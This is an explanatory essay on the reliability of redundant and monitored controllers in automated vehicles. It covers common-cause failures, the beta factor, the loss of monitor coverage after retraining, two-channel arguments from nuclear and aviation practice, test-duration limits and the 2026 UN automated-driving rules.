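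The test would probably not reveal the problem, because a cause that occurs once in 10,000 encounters has a 90% chance of not occurring in 1,000. The first sensor never missed a pedestrian, so the three sensors never failed together. This result shows, with 95% confidence, only that they fail together in less than 0.3% of encounters. The claimed rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is about 270 times lower, and the difference comes entirely from assuming that the sensors fail independently.

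The framework makes this assumption only for a first analysis and deals with dependent performance in a later section. Its example is rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery. Modeling the two effects as unrelated would underestimate the risk, because late detection would coincide too rarely with a long stopping distance. The developers therefore draw a network of causes and effects, with arrows from rain to both, and simulate many random encounters. They advise keeping even a weak influence in the network if it affects several sensors.

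A team can miss these influences if it tests factors one at a time. In another constructed example, a team tests whether four factors affect a sensor's detection distance. It first changes one factor at a time, in 100 runs, and finds no effect from the angle of the vehicle ahead, because it varies the angle only at low speed. It then tests all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each, for 96 runs, and finds that the angle does matter at high speed.

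If engineers know a shared cause, they can divide the test data by that cause, for example into wet and dry runs, and estimate the failure rates for each group. For causes they don't know, the framework supports the assumption that failures are independent with technical measures, such as using different types of sensor and training their models on separate data. These measures probably reduce the number of joint failures, but they do not show how many remain.

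### The beta factor

Safety engineers often allow for unknown shared causes with the beta factor, β, which is the share of a unit's failures that have a common cause. In the simplest version, a common cause disables every unit at once. If each of three units fails with a small probability p, a two-out-of-three vote fails with a probability of about

βp + 3((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers the common causes, and the second covers independent failures of two units. The table uses p = 0.2%, the average for the three sensors above.

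| β | Failure probability of the vote | Improvement over one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 167 times |
| 1% | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 63 times |
| 5% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 18 times |
| 10% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 2 times |

The faulty clock corresponds to a β of 5%. Voting can't improve on a single unit by more than a factor of 1/β, however reliable the units are.

β may be large for learned controllers. If all the joint collisions of the two Pluto driving planners count as common-cause failures, β is about 0.5, and voting would only halve the failure rate. Those two planners had the same design and training data, so a camera and a radar with separately trained models should have a lower β.

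It is hard to measure how much the checks improve reliability. The BMW framework mentions the beta factor (β), the share of a unit's failures that all the units have in common, but points out that failures are usually too rare to estimate it. With a β of 5% and a failure rate of 0.2% per unit, all the units fail together once in 10,000 encounters on average. Observing ten joint failures, enough for a rough estimate, would take about 100,000 encounters, which is as much testing as the calculation was supposed to avoid.

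β is also an average over all conditions. A pair of sensors might have a β of 1% in clear weather and 60% in fog, so a value measured in summer could be far too low for winter.

### Why coverage changes when the controller does

One shortcut for estimating a monitored controller's rate of undetected dangerous failures is to multiply its rate of dangerous failures by (1 − coverage). This is correct if both numbers come from the same controller in the same conditions. It can be badly wrong if the developer retrains the controller and keeps the old coverage figure.

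Suppose a controller causes 1,000 dangerous situations per million kilometres. In 900 of them, the car drifts towards a parked vehicle, and the monitor always prevents the crash. In the other 100, a cyclist comes out from behind a van, and the monitor always reacts too late. The monitor's coverage is 90%, and there are 100 accidents per million kilometres.

Retraining then removes 800 of the parked-vehicle situations but adds 20 with cyclists, so the controller now causes 220 dangerous situations. These lead to 120 accidents, rather than the 22 calculated from the old coverage. The controller causes 78% fewer dangerous situations than before, but the car has 20% more accidents because coverage has fallen to 45%, even though nobody changed the monitor.

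Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, describe the general problem. If θ(x) is the probability that the controller fails on input x, and C(x) is the probability that the monitor catches that failure, the probability of an uncaught failure is

E[θ] × (1 − E[C]) − Cov(θ, C).

If the monitor is weakest on the inputs where the controller fails most often, the covariance is negative and the simple product underestimates the uncaught failure rate. For example, a controller might fail on half of the hardest 1% of inputs and on 0.01% of the rest, while its monitor catches 20% of failures on the hard inputs and 95% on the others. C averages 94% over all inputs, so the simple product gives an uncaught failure rate of 0.03%. But almost all failures occur on the hard inputs, so the monitor catches only 21% of all failures, and the true rate is 0.4%.

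Much the same difficulty led many engineers to distrust N-version programming, yet Popov and Strigini observe that engineers usually accept checkers as obviously good practice. Both kinds of redundancy may be worthwhile, but with neither can a developer calculate the reliability of the whole system from separate tests of its parts. A change to the controller is certain not to make the whole system worse only if it causes no failure on any input the controller previously handled correctly. Retraining changes many weights at once, so developers can rarely be sure it meets this condition.

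The same reasoning limits what can be learned from fault injection. Popov and Strigini consider it a sound way to estimate coverage of radiation faults, because a more intense beam of the same radiation produces more faults of the same kinds. Artificial software faults may be quite unlike real ones, so a monitor could catch nearly all the artificial faults but few of the real ones. Likewise, a monitor that performs well on a deliberately damaged network may still miss errors learned in training.

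### Five stages of training

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether this happens in practice. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor, a conventional program that stayed the same throughout, used lidar to track objects ahead and braked when the car came too close to them.

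Each version of the network drove in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. A drive ended at the destination or at the first crash. The researchers then replayed the same actions with the monitor, but allowed it to brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this limit, an early false alarm might have slowed the car and kept it from reaching the dangerous situation, so they could not have judged whether the monitor would prevent that crash.

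These are the results in the lightest traffic:

| Training stage | Crashes per km, network alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

From stage 2 to stage 5, the network's own crash rate fell by 42%, but coverage fell from 0.76 to 0.57, and the car with its monitor crashed slightly more often. This pattern held at all four traffic levels. On average, the network's own crash rate fell from 0.60 to 0.42 per kilometre, while the rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174. An assessor who applied the stage 2 coverage to the stage 5 network would have predicted a rate of 0.107 with the monitor, which is 39% too low.

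The reversal was largest with twice as many other vehicles on the road. The stage 5 network crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 network without the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it. Terrosi and colleagues explain that the stage 5 network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, and that the remaining ones were harder for the monitor.

Training did not always have this effect. Coverage recovered a little at stage 4, and with the monitor, the controller was still much safer at stage 5 than at stage 1. The monitor reduced crashes at every stage.

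The experiment is far from real driving. Even the best version of the network crashed about every 3.4 kilometres without the monitor, and all five versions came from one training run. Terrosi and colleagues say the result proves that the effect can occur but doesn't show whether it is common. They suggest repeating the training several times and testing what happens if the network learns from the monitor's alarms. Learning from the alarms might make the network safer, but mainly by removing failures that the monitor can already catch.

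The set-up also favoured the monitor, because its false alarms could not cause an accident. The monitor raised a false alarm on 0.4% to 1% of safe time steps, or one every 10 to 25 seconds at ten steps per second. A manufacturer would have to make such a monitor less sensitive, which would probably lower its coverage further.

*Crafting ML components in safety critical systems* (Bondavalli, 2024) reports on classifiers that withhold an answer when they are uncertain. Two of these gave wrong answers on 5.1% and 6.5% of images. They were both wrong on the same image in about 4% of cases, compared with the 0.3% expected if their errors had been independent. These figures are averages over three datasets, so differences in difficulty between them may explain part of the overlap, but withholding uncertain answers did not make the remaining errors independent.

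### A channel that may be perfect

Multiplying probabilities is justified for a pair of channels when one of them is simple enough that it might have no design faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops the argument from the case of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so it might be free of design faults.

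Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if no design fault will ever make it fail dangerously, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. If the simple channel is perfect, the system does not fail.
2. If the simple channel is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex channel does.
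3. The simple channel is either perfect or imperfect for all demands, so a demand that is hard for the complex channel does not make imperfection any more likely.

The system therefore fails with probability at most p_A × p_B. If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, this bound is 10⁻⁵. The third step does not work for two ordinary channels, because both may fail on the same hard demands.

The assessors' estimates of p_A and p_B can still depend on each other. If the complex channel fails a test because someone misunderstood the requirements, the simple channel may have the same problem. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for causes common to both channels and assume that such a cause always defeats the system. The limit becomes approximately

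C + p_A × p_B.

With C = 10⁻⁵, the total in the example is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ each would lower their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

An incident with an Airbus A340 shows how such a cause can arise. On 8 February 2005, two of its engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to control the pumps. Both had known faults, and the one the system rated healthier could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer suppressed its alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

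The underlying mistake was in the rules for judging a computer's health, and it affected both the fuel computers and the warning. A monitor that checked each component against that component's requirements could have missed it. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring conditions taken from the safety argument for the whole aircraft, such as a minimum amount of fuel in each tank.

### Why a learned monitor rarely qualifies

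A single dangerous failure in testing proves a monitor imperfect, so p_B becomes 1 and the limit on the system's failure rate is p_A. A learned pedestrian detector that finds 99.9% of pedestrians may prevent many accidents, but it doesn't lower this limit because it is known to be imperfect.

Even when a learned monitor has no known failures, engineers lack the evidence to claim that it is perfect. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* that engineers can describe a network's function only statistically, because they can't train or test it on every possible input. The number of possible images with 512 × 512 pixels and 2²⁴ colours per pixel has about 1.9 million digits. A mathematical proof could cover all of them, but it would need an exact specification, and nobody has one for what counts as a pedestrian in an image.

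The stopping-distance calculation in a Simplex monitor and very small networks, such as the two satellite certificates that an existing tool could verify, are better candidates for this claim. But the claim has to cover the whole channel, including any learned model that supplies the obstacle distance.

*Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failures are so rare that they make practically no difference. This standard is slightly easier to meet, but a detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 is still far from meeting it.

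### How long would testing take?

A developer who cannot combine separate failure rates can instead test the whole system. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure probability per trial is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The same rule works for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands |
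| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |

Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible to show by testing that a system's probability of failure is as low as about 10⁻⁴ per demand. Such testing works only if the test cases occur as often as they would in real use and the testers can reliably recognise a wrong output. Both conditions are hard to meet for a learned driver, since dangerous scenes are rare and people may disagree about the right action.

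The second row is roughly the standard of an average human driver. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) puts the corresponding accident rate in Germany at 10⁻⁵ per hour. A hundred test cars driving eight hours a day would need just over a year without an accident to show that they meet this standard. One accident would raise the requirement to about 470,000 hours. Strictly, the count starts again after every retraining, because the earlier hours tested a different controller.

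Popov and colleagues use a model based on data about individual hazards to try to reduce the driving needed to estimate an accident rate. The model divides driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is going faster than 15 m/s and whether it has to brake. Recorded traffic shows how often cars move from one state to another, and separate tests can show how often the perception system misses a hazard and for how long. The model calculates the accident rate from these data.

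The recordings also show how demanding the target is. Stretches of fast driving between intersections that ended in braking at a similar speed lasted 21 seconds on average. If a car had to brake that often, meeting a target of 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour would mean having at most one accident in about 17 million braking events. Developers can use the model to work out how good the perception system must be, but it can't show that a real system is that good. Its result also depends on assumptions about how hazards and failures occur together.

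### What the rules require of cars

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes two parallel texts. UN Regulation 185 is binding in places that approve vehicles before sale, such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which must adopt it through their own laws. Countries can object to Regulation 185 or decline to apply it (United Nations, 2026).

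An automated car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must show this in a safety case, a documented argument backed by simulations, track tests and road driving. UN News (2026) also reports that manufacturers need an audited safety management system and must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible.

The rules set no fixed performance figures. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explains in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs that the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer whose safety case depends on independent channels would therefore have to provide its own justification for that independence.

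The rules also assume that a car's software does not learn while driving in a way that changes its behaviour. Without such learning, the monitor's coverage does not drift during a journey, but manufacturers can still install a retrained controller through a software update. The results of Terrosi and colleagues are a good reason to test the controller and monitor together before each such update.

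The EU already had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), with a consolidated version dated March 2026. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add the UN regulation to its approval system soon.

Manufacturers also use industry standards, but the BMW framework finds gaps in the three main ones:

- ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software. It assumes that the specified behaviour is safe and that engineers can correct every error they find, which is unrealistic for learned perception.
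- ISO 21448 covers the limits of perception and decision-making. For Level 3 and above, it suggests dividing a risk target for the whole vehicle among the components, but is vague about how to do so.
- ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning, but assumes that someone has already divided the target.

The step that these standards leave open is the one in which dependence between components matters most.

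### Aircraft and nuclear plants

Aviation and nuclear regulators have dealt with common-cause failure for much longer. Littlewood and Rushby describe the rules as they stood in 2012, when no single failure was allowed to cause a catastrophe on an airliner and any failure condition that could cause one had to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. They explain the figure with a fleet of 100 aircraft that fly 10 million hours in total over their lifetime. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic conditions, the rate of each must stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour to keep the expected number of catastrophes across the fleet to at most one.

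No one can test software to that level. Experts from certification authorities in Europe and the Americas therefore recommended fault-tolerance techniques, such as different versions of the software or a simple design, in addition to careful development.

Learned components fit poorly into this system. Forsberg and colleagues, some of whom work for the aircraft maker Saab, wrote in 2020 that standards bodies had only just begun to prepare for them. They advise against networks that keep learning during operation, and suggest surrounding a fixed network with several different monitors. Even so, they expect that using one in a real safety-critical system would be extremely difficult, and would consider it only for the most valuable uses.

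As of 2012, British nuclear guidance recommended that assessors accept no probability below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failure, however good the evidence. If two channels each failed once in 1,000 demands and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in a million demands, which is already below that limit. A third channel would therefore hardly change the reliability the operator could claim.
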